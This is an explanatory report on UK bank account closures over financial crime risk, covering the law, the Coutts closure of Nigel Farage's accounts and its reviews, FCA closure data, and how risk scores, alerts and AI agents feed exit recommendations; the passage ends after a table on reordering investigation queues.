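# Human review of bank account closures driven by financial crime risk

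## Why banks close accounts over financial crime risk

Banks close customers' accounts when they judge the risk of money laundering, fraud or other financial crime too high. The industry calls a bank's decision to end its relationship with a customer and close the accounts an "exit". Politicians and newspapers prefer "debanking", an often critical word for closing or refusing an account against the customer's wishes. The word became familiar in the UK in 2023, after the private bank Coutts decided to close the accounts of the politician Nigel Farage. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, asked 34 banks and payment firms why they had turned applicants away or had suspended or closed accounts. According to the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), by far the most common reasons were that the account was not being used or that the firm had concerns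 about financial crime.

Software does much of the early work in a financial crime case. It monitors payments, raises alerts and ranks customers by risk. Banks have also begun to use AI agents, which are built on language models and carry out multi-step tasks such as gathering records and drafting a case file. A member of staff may still sign the decision. Whether that person weighs the case or simply approves the AI's draft matters a great deal to the customer, who may never learn why the account was closed.

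### What a bank checks, and what it can do to an account

Under the Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds Regulations (2017), every UK bank must carry out customer due diligence, which means checking who a customer is and what the account is for. The bank must do this when it takes the customer on and again if it suspects money laundering. Where the risk is higher, it makes stricter checks, called enhanced due diligence. For people who hold prominent public functions, their families and their close associates, this includes looking into the source of their money and monitoring their transactions more closely. Banks' systems combine what the bank knows about a customer into a risk score, a number or band estimating the risk of financial crime. If a bank suspects such crime, it sends the authorities a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR), which in the UK goes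 to the National Crime Agency.

A closure ends the contract between bank and customer, while a refusal turns down an application before any contract exists. A freeze, or suspension, leaves the contract in place but stops the customer from using the account, and a restriction blocks only part of the service, such as a debit card. UK payment law allows a bank to stop a card or online access on reasonable grounds such as suspected fraud, if the contract gives it that right, and the bank must lift the block as soon as practicable once those grounds no longer apply. A freeze can also follow a report to the National Crime Agency. A bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money asks the agency for a defence against money laundering, in effect consent to proceed, and must hold the payment for up to seven days while the agency decides. If the agency refuses, the hold continues for a further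 31 days, which a court can extend to 186. A freeze that long may feel like a closure to a customer who cannot pay rent, but the bank can still lift it without a new contract.

### The bank's freedom to end the contract

UK law contains no general right to a bank account. A current account agreement is a framework contract, meaning a continuing contract for payment services, and either side can normally end it. The customer can leave at any time, though the contract may require up to a month's notice. The bank needs a termination clause and must give longer notice. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 required at least two months, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explained that a new regulation 51B raised the minimum to 90 days from 28 April 2026. A bank can give less notice, or none, where general contract law entitles it to treat the contract as void, unenforceable or discharged.

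Within those terms, a bank may close an account for ordinary commercial reasons. It may not discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and the Payment Accounts Regulations 2015 also prohibit discrimination against personal customers for their lawful political views. The Consumer Duty, the FCA's rule that firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, also applies to how a bank closes an account. None of these rules requires a bank to keep a particular customer. France, by comparison, gives residents a right to an account, and Belgium extends the right to businesses.

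The main UK exception is the basic bank account, a current account with no fees and no overdraft. Nine Treasury-designated banks must offer one to eligible people who are legally resident in the UK and cannot otherwise get an account. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) counted about 7.4 million of these accounts in June 2023. Banks have much less freedom to close these accounts, because Regulation 26 of the Payment Accounts Regulations permits closure only on listed grounds. The first is that the customer knowingly used the account, or tried to use it, for illegal purposes.

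The right to a basic bank account gives limited protection to someone a bank suspects of financial crime. A bank must refuse a basic account if opening it would breach the money laundering rules, and some providers run their financial crime checks before an applicant reaches the basic account form. Businesses and charities have no equivalent right.

### Exits the law requires and exits the bank chooses

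Anti-money-laundering law forces an exit in one main situation. Under regulation 31 of the 2017 money laundering regulations, in the part headed *Customer Due Diligence*, a bank that is unable to complete the required checks must stop transactions through the account, end the relationship and consider whether to report a suspicion. It may hand back the money on deposit, although if it has to make a report it needs official consent first. (Immigration law creates a separate duty to close, which the Home Office triggers by notifying the bank.)

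Suspicion alone does not oblige a bank to close an account. The FCA expects a bank to close an account it suspects a customer of using for crime, but recognises that the bank may keep it open if it reports its suspicion and, where necessary, obtains a defence from the National Crime Agency. A high risk score has even less legal force. It gives the bank a reason to examine the customer more closely and then decide whether it can manage the risk. The FCA says a bank should not maintain a relationship if it cannot manage the money laundering risk effectively, and acknowledges that this inability may result from weaknesses in the bank's own controls. An honest customer can therefore lose an account because the bank is poor at monitoring accounts of that type.

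In practice, the line between closures the law requires and those the bank chooses is less clear than regulation 31 suggests. Whether a bank is "unable" to complete its checks depends on what it asked for, how clearly it asked and how long it waited. The FCA's 2024 review found that some customers lost accounts, or failed to get them, because they struggled with information requests that were hard to understand or satisfy. Charities often raised this problem, and some could not fit roles such as treasurer into the bank's forms. A bank may record such a closure as a legal obligation when it depended on several of the bank's own choices, and a reviewer who accepts that label will not examine those choices.

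### Why closing is the cheaper mistake

A bank can err by keeping a criminal as a customer or by closing an innocent customer's account, and the two errors have different consequences for the bank. In October 2026 Bank of America faced more than $1.21 billion in US penalties after regulators found anti-money-laundering failures and late reporting of suspicious activity, according to International Business Times UK's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Fine Over Failure to Report* (2026). Banks incur such penalties for poor controls and missed reports, not merely because a customer turns out to be a criminal. A bank can keep a doubtful customer and stay within the law if it watches the account closely and reports promptly. But it has to keep watching, and every new alert is another chance to miss something, whereas closing the account ends that risk.

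As a hypothetical example, suppose a bank earns £150 a year from an account and spends £50 monitoring it, and a criminal customer would cost it £100,000 in investigations and penalties. The bank gains from keeping the account only if the chance that the customer is a criminal is below one in a thousand (£100 divided by £100,000). If it closes every account at that level of suspicion, it removes 999 innocent customers for each criminal, and its calculation leaves out their losses. If each wrongful closure cost the bank £500 in complaint handling and redress, the threshold would rise to about six in a thousand, so customers' ability to challenge closures affects how readily banks close accounts. If enhanced due diligence costs more than the £150 the account earns, the bank loses money even on a customer it believes to be honest.

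That last situation is close to what the US Treasury described in its De-risking Strategy of April 2023, which Congress had ordered in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. De-risking means ending relationships with whole categories of customer instead of managing the risk of each one. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Department Announces 2023 De-Risking Strategy* (2023) named profitability as the primary factor in these decisions, and the cost of anti-money-laundering compliance as one influence on profitability. The customers in most difficulty were smaller money transmission businesses, non-profits working in high-risk countries and foreign banks that send few payments through the US. Rosenberg (2023), in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, a speech to officials from five other countries, added further drivers,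 including unclear regulatory expectations and the risk that dealing with a customer damages the bank's reputation.

Critics disagreed over how much the government had caused these closures. The law firm Davis Polk argued that the Treasury had played down soaring compliance costs and the fear of enforcement, which make some accounts unprofitable however a bank runs them. It also noted, as the Strategy had, that official guidance favours judging customers individually, which differs from what banks believe their examiners want. Just Security's *Treasury is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-risking* attributed this difference to examiners' incentives, because they face consequences when a bank facilitates crime but none when it drops a customer. Even an examiner who follows the manual can encourage banks to drop money transmitters and charities by asking mostly about them.

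Profitability and regulation are hard to separate as causes because regulation sets much of the cost of serving a customer. Revenue also matters. According to Just Security, a small money transmitter with impeccable records may struggle to find a bank, while banks compete for the business of large-scale financial criminals. An account closure for these reasons is weak evidence that the customer did anything wrong.

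The Treasury's modest remedies were training for examiners, more consistent supervision and a study of the notice banks give. The Treasury focused on "wholesale, indiscriminate decisions about broad categories of customers", although the 2020 Act's definition also covers decisions about a single customer. Just Security objected that this focus leaves out superficial and arbitrary judgements about individuals. The objection is stronger where banks use risk scores, because if a score depends heavily on a customer's country or line of business, a bank can close the accounts of an entire category of customers one at a time, and each closure will look like the result of an individual assessment.

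The reasons for account closures in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 review included "non-specific financial crime concerns", such as general unease about a customer group and reluctance to pay for enhanced due diligence. In the United States, the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) described "three strikes and you're out" as a common policy for using suspicious activity reports (SARs) in decisions about customers, and warned that it might no longer survive regulators' scrutiny. A SAR records a suspicion, and three SARs may concern the same misunderstood pattern of payments.

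### The banks' case

Banks see payments and documents but rarely know what a payment is for, and criminals work hard to look ordinary. A typical case starts when another bank reports that stolen money has reached a customer's account. The customer may be a money mule, someone who moves criminal money for others, and the bank has to work out whether the person knew the money was criminal. Cifas, a fraud prevention body, recorded 409,000 cases of fraudulent conduct in 2022, of which nearly 40,000 involved bank accounts with signs of mule activity. Its members prevented more than £1.3 billion of fraud losses that year through its shared database.

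A bank that refuses to serve a fraudster protects potential victims, and the law expects it to do so without waiting for a conviction. *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say 'no', safely* (Thiruchelvam, 2026) describes the ability to turn a customer away as a basic risk management tool. Some large banks also told the FCA that fraudsters might be behind part of the public criticism of frozen accounts. The need to prevent fraud justifies letting banks act on incomplete evidence, but not on evidence that nobody has read. The FCA also expects that anti-money-laundering rules alone will rarely make it necessary to decline a customer relationship.

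### What a customer loses

A person who loses their only account may have nowhere to receive wages and no easy way to pay for everyday things. Other ways of paying often cost more, and fewer places take cash. An account with a payment firm may be an alternative, but it lacks the deposit protection of a bank account. The closure may also affect later applications. The FCA has received complaints that Cifas markers, which are entries in a shared fraud database, were keeping people from opening accounts, even basic ones.

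A small firm has less protection, because it has no right to a basic account. Without an account it cannot easily collect what customers owe or pay its staff and suppliers, and a sound business can run short of cash while it looks for another bank. The damage can spread well beyond the firm. In 2012, during a famine in Somalia, US banks closed the accounts of Somali-American companies that sent families' money home. The banks said they could not manage the risk of transfers to a country where designated terrorist groups operated. Just Security reported that, years later, those companies relied mainly on couriers carrying cash, which is much harder for the authorities to trace.

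### The route of a case

A case usually begins with an alert, which may come from monitoring software, a member of staff or another bank. An investigator or an AI agent gathers the customer's records into a case file. A person, a rule or an AI agent then makes an exit recommendation, a proposal based on the file that the bank end its relationship with the customer. Someone at the bank decides whether to do so. The decision counts as meaningful human review only if that person actually weighs the case and has the authority, information and time to decide differently. If the bank decides to close the account, it notifies the customer and explains as much as the secrecy around suspicious activity reports (SARs) allows. The customer can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms and can order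 a bank to keep an account open or reopen it.

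## The Coutts closure of 2023 and the regulator's review

Most account closures leave little trace outside the bank. Coutts's decision to end its relationship with Nigel Farage is an exception, because Farage obtained and published some of the bank's internal papers. NatWest Group, which owns Coutts, then appointed a law firm to investigate. A committee decided on the closure after colleagues had raised concerns about press coverage. No risk score drove the decision, so the faults the lawyers found were in human decision-making.

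### The decision and the exit letters

The law firm Travers Smith (2023) traced the case to a periodic review of Farage as a customer. Press reports had come to light in January 2022 about his comments on the Black Lives Matter movement, and in April 2022 about his alleged links to Russia. Coutts thought being seen to serve him could harm its reputation, and it referred the case to its Wealth Businesses Reputational Risk Committee to consider ending the relationship. The accounts' profitability was not a material factor at that stage.

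The committee met in November 2022 and decided that Coutts should end its relationship with Farage. NatWest Group approved the decision in March 2023, and a group-level committee discussed it in April to understand the reasons. According to the April minutes, the chair of the first committee was to find out whether NatWest's retail bank would accept Farage if he applied for an account there. The chair asked later that day and was told that it would not.

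On 14 April 2023 Coutts told Farage by telephone that it was closing his accounts. He asked why, but Coutts gave no adequate answer and referred him to letters that would follow that day. Coutts did tell him that this was a "commercial exit", but neither letter, one for his personal account and one for his business, gave any explanation. He complained by email on 19 April. About two weeks after the first call, a senior Coutts manager phoned him and explained the decision.

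### The papers, the resignations and the settlement

On 29 June Farage posted a video saying that an unnamed bank was closing his accounts. The group offered him an account at NatWest only after this, on the instructions of its chief executive, Alison Rose. On 4 July the BBC published an article suggesting that Farage did not have enough money to remain a Coutts customer. The BBC later apologised for the article, as International Business Times' *Farage row takes down another top exec at UK bank group* reported. Coutts had a wealth threshold of £1 million in investments or borrowing, or £3 million in deposits, but Travers Smith found that it was not a relevant factor in the decision.

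Farage had asked Coutts for the personal data it held on him, as data protection law allows. In July he received and published a 40-page document with extracts from the paper staff had written for the November meeting. One ground for ending the relationship was that he was at odds with the bank's "position as an inclusive organization", a phrase quoted in *UK Regulator Probes NatWest and Coutts Bank Over Account Closures* (2023). Morningstar's *NatWest CEO apologises to Nigel Farage after Coutts closure row* reports that Rose apologised to him for "deeply inappropriate comments" in the papers and said they did not reflect the bank's view.

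On 25 July Rose acknowledged that she had talked to a BBC journalist about Farage's relationship with Coutts, and called this a serious error of judgment. The board at first expressed full confidence in her. After the Chancellor and Downing Street made their concerns known, the board held an emergency meeting late that night, and she resigned within hours, according to Morningstar's *NatWest shares slide after Alison Rose resigns*. Peter Flavel, the chief executive of Coutts, left a day later.

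Coutts never carried out the closure, and Farage was still a customer when Travers Smith delivered its first findings in September 2023. The dispute lasted until March 2025, when the two sides announced a settlement and an apology from the bank in a joint statement reported by LBC's *Farage and NatWest agree to settle debanking dispute* (2025). The terms are confidential. LBC's *Nigel Farage agrees to settle debanking row with NatWest* cited a Sky News report that Farage would drop his threat of legal action, and added that the bank had allegedly agreed to pay undisclosed damages. The joint statement did not publicly resolve why Coutts had wanted him to leave.

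### Why the committee chose to exit him

The first phase of the Travers Smith review gives the fullest account of the Coutts closure. The FCA had told NatWest that it expected an independent review, and Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, said the reviewers must have access to all the necessary information and people. NatWest did not limit the Travers Smith lawyers' access, and within eight weeks they read a large volume of documents and interviewed many witnesses. But NatWest was also their client, and it published only a summary. The people whom the lawyers criticised had no formal opportunity to respond before the findings were final. The lawyers reached their conclusions on the balance of probabilities, from evidence that they described as not entirely consistent.

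The lawyers concluded that the exit was "predominantly a commercial decision". By a measure it applied to all customers in the higher-risk groups, Coutts earned much less from Farage than it spent on maintaining his accounts, and it expected the gap to widen once he paid off his mortgage. The committee also worried about how other customers, staff and investors would see the bank if it served him, given his public statements on the environment, race, gender and migration. It feared looking hypocritical, because those statements did not seem to fit NatWest's official "Purpose" or the status of Coutts as a B Corp, a certification for companies that meet social and environmental standards. In the lawyers' view, these concerns about reputation supported the decision but did not determine it. They found no evidence that his support for Brexit or his party affiliations played a part.

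Their main argument was that the committee would very probably have kept Farage as a client if his accounts had been commercially viable, since none of the hostile press coverage pointed to illegal conduct. They acknowledged that the committee had never considered that scenario.

The lawyers' own chronology shows a problem with the label "commercial". Farage's case went to the committee because of concern about reputation, and the committee then decided to exit him because his accounts were making a loss. It would probably have kept him if he had been profitable, but it might never have discussed him without the newspaper coverage. The second phase of the review later established that Coutts had no systematic way of identifying loss-making customers for a possible exit. A reviewer needs to know why a committee was considering a customer in the first place, as well as why it approved the exit.

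A risk category also affected the commercial case, although no score drove the decision. Coutts classed Farage as a politically exposed person (PEP), the legal term for someone who holds a prominent public function, and such customers cost more to monitor. Travers Smith found that Coutts was wrong to keep him in that category in May 2022. The firm thought the mistake made little difference, because Coutts would otherwise have rated him an ordinary high-risk customer, with similar screening and costs, and it considered the bank's reasons for that rating reasonable. The loss on his accounts still depended partly on an earlier judgement about risk, which a reviewer of a "commercial" exit will miss by looking only at income and costs.

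Travers Smith found that Coutts had a contractual right to close the accounts on 60 days' notice, that it had followed its own policies in deciding to do so, and that the decision was not discriminatory and did not breach FCA rules. Two months later, when the lawyers finished their analysis of data protection, they found that NatWest had complied only in part. It had probably broken the rules on sensitive personal data in handling a small part of the information it held about Farage's political opinions. It had also fallen short on fairness and transparency. The October 2023 announcement that the exit was lawful therefore needs qualifying.

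### Farage's objection

Farage maintained that Coutts had removed him as a customer for his political views, and he cited the committee paper as evidence. The lawyers accepted that the published extracts could easily give that impression and called the tone of some of the commentary inappropriate and ill-advised. But they said staff wrote the paper before the meeting, so it did not record what the committee decided or why.

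That is fair, because a committee can reject the reasoning in a paper and still accept its recommendation. But the lawyers then had to reconstruct the reasons from documents and from interviews held after the affair became a national scandal, when a commercial explanation was much easier to defend than a political one. Some earlier evidence does support their conclusion. In April 2023, more than two months before Farage went public, Coutts told him the exit was commercial, and Rose said she had heard the same explanation that month.

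The two sides also disagreed less about the facts than the public argument suggested. Travers Smith accepted that Farage's public statements played some role in the closure because of the risk to the bank's reputation, and that many people would regard the subjects of those statements as political. According to the firm, his opinions counted against him only because the bank feared how others would react to them, a distinction that may matter little to a customer who has lost an account.

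### How Coutts treated him after the decision

Travers Smith was more critical of what followed. The bank's central exits team had correctly classified the case as unrelated to financial crime, and Coutts had a standard letter for such cases that gave the customer reasons. Staff mistakenly used the financial crime letter, which did not give reasons.

The lawyers called this a potential breach of FCA principles on fair treatment, clear communication and proper control of the business. They did not call it a definite breach because both the FCA and the Financial Ombudsman Service had said that banks do not always have to explain a closure. The UK has since changed its rules on notice and reasons. The strongest point against Coutts was that it had broken its own practice in a case with no commercial secret to protect and no risk of tipping off a suspect.

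The bank also mishandled his complaint. His email of 19 April did not contain the word "complaint", and nobody logged it as one until 4 August. FCA rules required a prompt written acknowledgement and a response within eight weeks, and that deadline had already passed. The lawyers considered this a definite breach.

Travers Smith also found that Rose had passed confidential information about Farage to the BBC, although nobody had leaked detailed financial information such as account balances. She honestly believed that he had already confirmed he was a Coutts customer, but she had not checked. The group also did not consider how to correct the false public impression of his finances. Given these failings, the missing reasons and the late complaint, Travers Smith concluded that Coutts had failed to treat Farage fairly. It stressed that only the regulator could decide whether the bank had broken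 FCA rules.

### Why a committee was not enough

The committee had the authority to keep Farage and, if Travers Smith is right, considered his case as a whole, both of which meaningful human review requires. But its members worked from a paper that contained inappropriate commentary, and the bank had put Farage in the wrong category. Coutts did not tell him about the exit until five months after the meeting, so he could not correct a mistake or bring the bank more business before the members decided. The group-level committee discussed the case in April 2023, after the group had already given its approval.

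Review by a committee is therefore not always meaningful human review. Six people who rely on the same paper can miss the same error as easily as one person can, unless somebody has the job of checking the paper against the customer's records. The danger is the same if an AI agent drafts the paper. A clear record of the reasons matters too, because without one nobody can later test whether the decision was sound. In Farage's case, a team of lawyers took eight weeks to work out the committee's reasons, and few customers will get that much attention.

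### Other exits at Coutts

The second phase of the review, which Travers Smith (2023) completed in November, covered exits at Coutts over the two years to 28 July 2023. NatWest identified just over 10,000 closed accounts. Many had been closed by the customer or after the customer's death, and others because they were dormant. Excluding these left 897 closures of interest. The lawyers selected 100 across 12 categories of exit, including 26 accounts held by 10 PEPs or people and entities associated with them. They then dropped 16 that were not relevant or had too little documentation to assess. This left 84 accounts in 65 cases, because Coutts sometimes closed the accounts of relatives or business associates together.

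Dropping poorly documented cases was unavoidable, but it may have made the results look better than the reality, because a bank is least likely to have weighed a case properly when it kept almost no record of it.

The lawyers found that Coutts made exit decisions at three levels. A private banker could decide with a managing director's approval. A forum called Private Banking Triage first reviewed cases involving reputation, and could decide them or send them on. The most serious cases went to the committee that had considered Farage. The lawyers found the decisions at all three levels appropriate and broadly in line with the bank's policies, with no evidence of discrimination and no sign that anyone had lost an account over political views. However, inconsistency with NatWest's "Purpose" was the main reason for one exit and a substantial reason for another, though neither case involved politics.

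Whether Coutts followed its own policy is a weak test, because it had few formal procedures for identifying and escalating exits unrelated to financial crime. It had no agreed definitions of the grounds for an exit and no guidance on how serious a problem had to be, except where a customer had moved to a country it did not serve. Private bankers and the triage forum had hardly any written guidance. More than half of the cases involved customers who brought in little money, yet the bank had no objective standard for deciding which of them should go. Customers in the same position could get different results depending on who looked after them.

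Exits were largely manual and depended on the private banker's accuracy. In over half of the cases, Travers Smith found both flaws in the internal steps and material deficiencies in the exit letter or in how the bank communicated its decision. The internal flaws probably did not affect customers directly, but the problems with letters may have. In some cases, the bank's record-keeping also fell short of its own requirements.

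The lawyers identified potential breaches of regulation in 13 of the 65 cases, or 20%. In four, Coutts gave less than 60 days' notice and so may have breached the Payment Services Regulations. Six raised questions about fair treatment and seven about communication with the customer, mostly because Coutts had not given reasons when its own policies required them. In two cases, its contract with the customer also required reasons. Some cases are counted in more than one of these categories. Travers Smith did not regard this as a widespread problem. The sample was not random, so the 20% is not a reliable estimate for all 897 closures.

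Their recommendations included:

- a formal process for exits unrelated to financial crime, with defined categories and thresholds;
- an extra check that each proposed exit fits its category and that staff have recorded the right reasons;
- a consistent way to identify customers who bring in too little, and to consider reasons for keeping them;
- a decision on when such customers should first get a chance to bring in more business;
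- clearer guidance on accounts connected to the customer, and better training on exit letters;
- fuller records of decisions, letters, calls and complaints.

The extra check comes closest to a real review because someone must compare the stated reason with the facts. NatWest accepted all the recommendations from both phases. In NatWest Group's *Key findings from Phase 2 of Travers Smith review* (2023), the new chief executive of Coutts, Mohammad Syed, apologised to customers whose experience had fallen short. The group promised a review of its exit letters, mandatory training on complaints and a programme to remove the PEP label from customers who no longer needed it. It had already committed to keeping customers' lawful beliefs out of decisions to accept or exit them, according to Scottish Financial News' *NatWest Group publishes key findings from Phase 1 of Travers Smith review*.

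The FCA opened its own inquiry into NatWest and Coutts. In a statement on NatWest Group, the regulator said the first Travers Smith report had highlighted potential breaches, and that it was reviewing both firms' governance, systems and controls. It planned to interview staff and use its statutory powers to demand information. NatWest confirmed in December 2023 that this work was continuing. Neither announcement gave a result. Unlike formal enforcement cases, supervisory work of this kind often ends without a published finding.

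### What 34 firms told the FCA

The Farage case raised the question of how many other people had lost accounts, and why. In August 2023, after an exchange of letters with the Chancellor, the FCA asked 34 firms for data. They included banks and building societies that together held over 90% of their part of the current account market, and a sample of the largest payments firms, which offer accounts but are not banks. All 34 replied. The main results cover the year from July 2022 to June 2023.

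The FCA calculated a closure rate for each firm and published the range across firms, leaving out the quarter with the lowest rates and the quarter with the highest. It could not give a total number of closures because some firms had counted customers and others had counted accounts.

| Type of account and firm | Applications declined | Accounts suspended | Accounts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, all firms | 0.1–6.7% | 0.1–2.3% | 0.2–3.4% |
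| Personal, banks and building societies | 0.2–7.7% | 0.03–1.5% | 0.1–2.6% |
| Personal, payments firms | 0–2.8% | 3.1–25.5% | 2.4–44.9% |
| Business, all firms | 0.2–11.4% | 0.05–1.8% | 1.0–6.9% |
| Business, banks and building societies | 0.4–11.7% | 0.04–1.3% | 0.5–5.3% |
| Business, payments firms | 0–10.1% | 0.5–2.9% | 5.4–20.5% |
| Basic bank accounts | 1.0–35.7% | 0.03–1.8% | 0.4–1.8% |

These figures are only a rough guide. A small firm counts as much as a large bank. Some firms sent numbers that implied rates above 100%, which the FCA discarded. The FCA also could not always tell whether a zero meant that a firm had no cases or that it had not answered. Because the rates include dormant accounts, whose owners may not have noticed the closure, they do not measure how many people lost an account they were using.

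Payments firms generally closed and suspended a larger proportion of their accounts than banks did. The FCA thought this was partly because payments firms made lighter checks on new customers. Some let people open an account quickly and asked for more documents only when the balance grew or the customer tried to withdraw money, freezing the account in the meantime. The freeze could last a long time if the customer was slow to reply or the firm had too few experienced staff. Such firms told the FCA that they relied on automated monitoring and froze accounts when it flagged a suspicious payment. In the winter of 2020–21 the FCA had found a similar problem at some newer banks, which restricted accounts before fully investigating the activity. Most customers of payments firms probably also have a current account elsewhere, which limits the harm from a freeze or closure.

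Firms most often cited financial crime and dormant accounts as their reasons. The FCA separated the financial crime cases in which the firm suspected a crime from those in which the customer had not supplied enough documents, such as proof of address. For business accounts, some firms also mentioned the cost of serving the customer or of complying with financial crime rules. But several firms put more than half of their personal account suspensions under "other", so the true mix of reasons is uncertain.

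The FCA had also asked firms about politics, and they reported four cases and four further complaints in which the stated reason was the expression of an opinion. The regulator followed these up and concluded that the real reason was different, in most cases the customer's behaviour, such as racist language towards staff. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said when announcing the findings that no firm had reported closing accounts primarily over political views, but that "further work is needed for us to be sure".

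The data did not include Farage's own case. TechRound reported that the FCA left it out because Coutts never went through with the closure, and that Farage was among those outraged by the omission. Including the case might not have changed the headline finding, which concerned the primary reason for each closure. On Travers Smith's analysis, the primary reason at Coutts was commercial. The FCA also asked whether political opinion had been a factor at all. It received one report of this, which it rejected after further enquiries. That answer depended on firms having recorded their secondary reasons, and many had trouble recording even the primary one.

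### The 2024 follow-up

A year later the FCA published the results of further work, which included reading a sample of case files. Dormancy and financial crime were still the most common reasons for closures, and the regulator again saw no evidence that firms had closed accounts over political views. It did not give new closure rates.

When staff at several firms checked individual cases by hand, they had to change the reasons they had reported in the earlier data. Some firms had not kept the files, and others had notes too brief to explain the decision. Many could not say how many applications they had refused, or accounts they had closed, for customers in a particular line of business. A regulator that relies on a firm's list of reasons has not checked those reasons against the files, much like a manager who signs a closure without opening the file.

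The same problem limited the search for political closures. The FCA tried to find cases involving politicians, activists and media personalities, but the firms in its pilot had no easy way to identify such people unless they were PEPs. It found nothing improper in the few cases it could examine. Instead of extending the search, the FCA asked a senior manager at each firm to sign a statement that the firm had not closed accounts over lawful views and had the controls to be confident of this. The statements made a named person at each firm answerable, but the firms were still reporting on their own conduct.

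Firms used the term "reputational risk" loosely. Some files reasonably explained how the customer could damage the firm's standing. In others, the worry was actually something else, such as staff safety, or the FCA could not tell what it was. For example, the FCA could not see how a customer with a spent conviction for a non-violent offence (an old conviction that the law no longer requires people to disclose in most situations) threatened a bank's reputation. Firms invariably lacked clear internal guidance on when reputation should decide a case, and the same firm might use the term in different ways.

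Banks that must offer basic accounts are not allowed to refuse one because of reputational risk. The FCA found no evidence that these banks mentioned basic accounts when they closed a customer's account for that reason, so those customers could miss out on a basic account as well.

Charities told the FCA about confusing requests for information and practical obstacles. Several said a bank had required all signatories to visit a branch together before it would change the names on an account. Banks also had difficulties, for instance with a charity that had more than 100 trustees. Some people with learning disabilities could not get an account because the bank assumed they needed someone with power of attorney to act for them. Others, including homeless people, lacked the usual documents, and the bank did not tell them it would accept alternatives.

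Whole sectors also had trouble, including pawnbroking, defence and adult entertainment. Several firms said they would in principle accept customers from adult entertainment, but the FCA saw examples of the same firms refusing them or closing their accounts, usually on grounds of financial crime or reputation. People in the adult entertainment industry said that using a personal account for work revealed their real names to clients and exposed them to blackmail. Banks also reportedly closed the accounts of these workers' relatives.

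Representatives of Muslim communities raised concerns that banks' software flagged certain words and that applicants with "Muslim-sounding" names were more likely to be refused. The FCA reported these concerns but had not established that they were true. It said that firms using automated screening should monitor it for worse outcomes among particular groups.

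## How software and AI agents arrive at an exit recommendation

Financial crime cases begin with software more often than with a staff-written paper like the one the Coutts committee used about a well-known customer. By the time an investigator opens the file, the bank's systems have scored the customer, flagged certain payments and given the account a place in a queue. An error in any of these steps can carry through to the exit recommendation.

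### The risk score

Banks use software for two separate tasks, giving each customer a risk score and flagging suspicious behaviour (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023, *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*). The risk score draws on the identity records and banking habits that the bank asks customers about, and it often determines how soon the bank checks those details again. Typical factors in the score are the type of customer, the countries involved and the products used.

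The research behind such factors can be limited. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study of 181 customers of a Mexican financial institution that found longer-standing customers were riskier. The researchers did not test this result on other customers, so it may hold only for those 181.

*JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which a language model produces a score. Ordinary code first checks each customer's activity against eight red flags, such as a cash deposit of $10,000 or more. Where the official guidance gives no amount, as with "frequent" cash deposits, the code flags customers at or above the 95th percentile. This threshold flags about one customer in twenty even if all of them are honest, and people in cash trades are likely to be among those flagged.

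The language model then received the red flags, a summary of the account's activity and the customer's profile. It estimated the probability that the customer's occupation was high risk in itself and the probability that the customer was high risk. The score is the product of the two. If two customers both get 0.6 for the second probability, but their occupations are rated 0.8 and 0.2, their scores are 0.48 and 0.12, a fourfold difference that comes from their occupations rather than their payments. Occupation can also count twice, because it is part of the profile the model uses to estimate the second probability.

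On synthetic data published by Scotiabank, a Canadian bank, the system ranked a random high-risk customer above a random low-risk one 92% of the time, compared with 83% for counting red flags. Scotiabank had decided which customers were high risk, so the result shows that the system's rankings closely match the bank's judgment, not that it can identify launderers. Scoring all 195,789 customers cost about $9, so a bank could afford to rescore everybody often.

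### Alerts and name matches

A monitoring system raises an alert when a payment, an account or a customer crosses a threshold. Older systems use fixed rules, while statistical systems estimate a probability. Jensen and Iosifidis write the statistical rule as F(x) ≥ ε, where x describes the activity, F(x) is the estimated probability that the bank should report it to the authorities, and ε is the threshold. F(x) does not estimate whether the bank should close the account, which also depends on whether the bank could manage the risk in some other way.

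Most alerts are false, and a bank that raises the threshold to avoid false alerts will miss more crime. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) tested several models on synthetic payments, about one in a thousand of which was laundering. At a strict threshold, one model raised 72 alerts, and 64 of them were correct. The test period had 1.43 million transactions, so it probably contained around 1,400 laundering payments, and the model missed more than 95% of them.

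Nahimana and Gaba argue that staff must be able to explain an alert in terms of what happened in the account, especially if the bank may act against the customer. Their example is an account whose transaction rate rises sixfold within an hour and which then sends money to seven new recipients in the next thirty minutes. An investigator can check that description against the records and ask the customer about it, whereas the customer couldn't respond to a score of 0.87.

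Other alerts come from information outside the account. Screening software compares customers' names with sanctions lists, lists of politically exposed persons and news reports about crime (known in banks as "adverse media"). It has to allow for different spellings, so it also returns people who only have similar names. An investigator needs a second detail, such as a date of birth or an address, to check that the customer is the person named, and a news article may not provide one. Even a correct match may mean little if the article reports an allegation that a court later rejected.

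### Choosing which accounts to investigate

A bank with more alerts than investigators must decide which accounts to review first. It may also use a graph neural network, a model that analyses accounts as a web connected by transfers, to trace where money went. The model also scores each account, and using those scores to improve the order of review seems natural.

In *DOiT*, Hong, Lim and Kim (2026) tested whether this works. They took the top accounts from a queue ranked by a separate model and added up to five trading partners of each. A graph network then reordered this larger group, and the researchers compared the two queues at the same length. They counted an account as positive if it sent or received a transfer labelled as laundering or, in the HOFINET dataset, as anomalous. All the data were synthetic, and the table gives averages over ten runs.

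| Dataset and original queue | Positives in first 100, original queue | After reordering by Multi-GNN | After reordering by GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLWorld, stronger queue | 89 | 83 | 82 |
| AMLWorld, weaker queue | 39 | 42 | 44 |
| AMLNet, stronger queue | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| AMLNet, weaker queue | 68 | 87 | 86 |
| HOFINET | 90.5 | 83.1 | 84.2 |

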